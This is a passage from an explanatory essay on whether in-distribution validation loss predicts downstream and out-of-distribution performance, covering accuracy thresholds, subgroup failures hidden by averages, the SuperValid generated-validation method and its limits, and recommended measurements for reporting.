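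Defenders of scaling laws can reply that accuracy makes smooth progress look irregular. Suppose a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right and has the same chance of success on each. Raising that chance from 50% to 70% cuts the loss per token from 0.69 to 0.36, but accuracy rises only from 0.1% to 3%. Raising it from 70% to 90% then lifts accuracy to 35%, so accuracy appears to jump even though the loss falls steadily. Lourie and colleagues agree that using a different metric can sometimes remove such jumps, but they cite evidence that some remain.

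This reply cannot explain the results on molecules and tables. Most of the chemical tasks and six of the eight tabular ones are scored by the size of a numerical error, which has no threshold as accuracy does, so a rise in error means that performance is actually getting worse.

Average OOD scores may also hide failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang et al., 2025) found meaningful groups of OOD images for which higher ID accuracy did not come with higher OOD accuracy, even though it did on the full test set. For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 80% on 900 OOD images but falls from 60% to 40% on another 100, overall accuracy still rises from 69% to 76%, even though the model would be worse for a user whose data resembles the 100 images.

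The existence of such groups doesn't show how often users will encounter them. Salaudeen and colleagues searched for images on which the usual relation fails, and such a search will find some by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the groups share a recognisable theme. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* adds that many popular OOD tests don't include changes that make shortcuts harmful, so a strong positive relation on those tests is weak evidence that shortcuts are harmless elsewhere.

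How often transfer stalls or worsens in these studies depends on both the target task and what the developer scales. In the chemical experiments, making the model larger never produced a negative correlation after fine-tuning, but training it for longer did on 26 of 36 tasks.

### Building better validation text

If ordinary ID validation predicts transfer poorly, developers might choose validation text that is closer to the abilities they care about. Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SuperValid*, developed a way to generate such text for language models. They grouped 16 benchmarks into six domains, such as knowledge, reasoning and code generation. For each domain, the method has four steps:

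1. A language model extracts the concepts and kinds of reasoning that the benchmark questions require.
2. A search finds web pages related to each concept.
3. Another language model removes pages that are not relevant enough.
4. A language model rewrites the remaining material as new text, with questions, explanations and solutions at several levels of difficulty.

Sun and colleagues then used the loss on this text to predict a model's average benchmark score in the domain. They fitted an S-shaped curve that starts at the score expected from guessing and approaches 100% as the loss falls. Across their experiments, the average squared error was 0.00151, so predictions were typically off by about four percentage points.

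Simpler validation texts gave less accurate predictions on the knowledge benchmarks. The typical error was 2.6 points with the full method, 4.8 points with the web pages alone, and 8.5 points with the benchmark questions and their correct answers. The last error may be the largest because loss on the questions depends heavily on their format.

Loss on the generated text also tracked benchmark performance more consistently when the training data changed. Sun and colleagues trained a model on one trillion tokens, then on another trillion with a larger share of synthetic text. After the switch, the relation between ordinary validation loss and benchmark performance shifted abruptly, while the relation for loss on the generated text stayed nearly continuous. This is useful because many developers now change the data mixture during training.

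These results are promising but partly circular, because Sun and colleagues built the validation text from the same benchmarks whose scores they wanted to predict. The main errors also measure how well the curves fit models already used in the fitting, so they are weaker evidence of accuracy on new models. A Qwen model rewrote the text, so the Qwen models tested might have a lower loss because the style is familiar. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that losses per token are hard to compare between models with different tokenizers.

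In the molecule case, masked-token loss improved even on the target molecules, while predictions of their properties often got worse. Changing the validation inputs would not have prevented this failure, because the pre-training objective itself was a poor measure of how well the model would predict those properties.

### Measurements to report beside an ID curve

A developer therefore needs to measure loss on the target task, using its labels. If the model will be fine-tuned, they need to fine-tune it at several scales, since probe results may differ from fine-tuning results. Accuracy or another practical score is also worth reporting, because users may care about a threshold that the loss does not show.

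Studies with several targets should report the result for each one as well as the average. In the chemical study, the correlation between pre-training length and the quality of fine-tuned predictions was 0.77 for one vibrational energy and −0.77 for toxicity. Averaging the two would suggest that pre-training length made no difference.

Testing only the final model can miss a better earlier checkpoint. Sagawa and Kojima recommend testing checkpoints regularly on a small validation set from the target task. But small sets are noisy. With 1,000 examples and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so the best of 17 equally good checkpoints could look about two points better than it really is. Measuring the chosen checkpoint's actual performance requires a test set that wasn't used to choose it.

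The validation data should also differ from the training data in the way the developer expects future data to differ. For a forecasting model, it could be the most recent months, and for a medical model, patients from another hospital. Anyone publishing an OOD curve should state which validation data they used to choose the model at each point, because in the tabular experiments the same training data could produce a rising or a falling curve depending on that choice.
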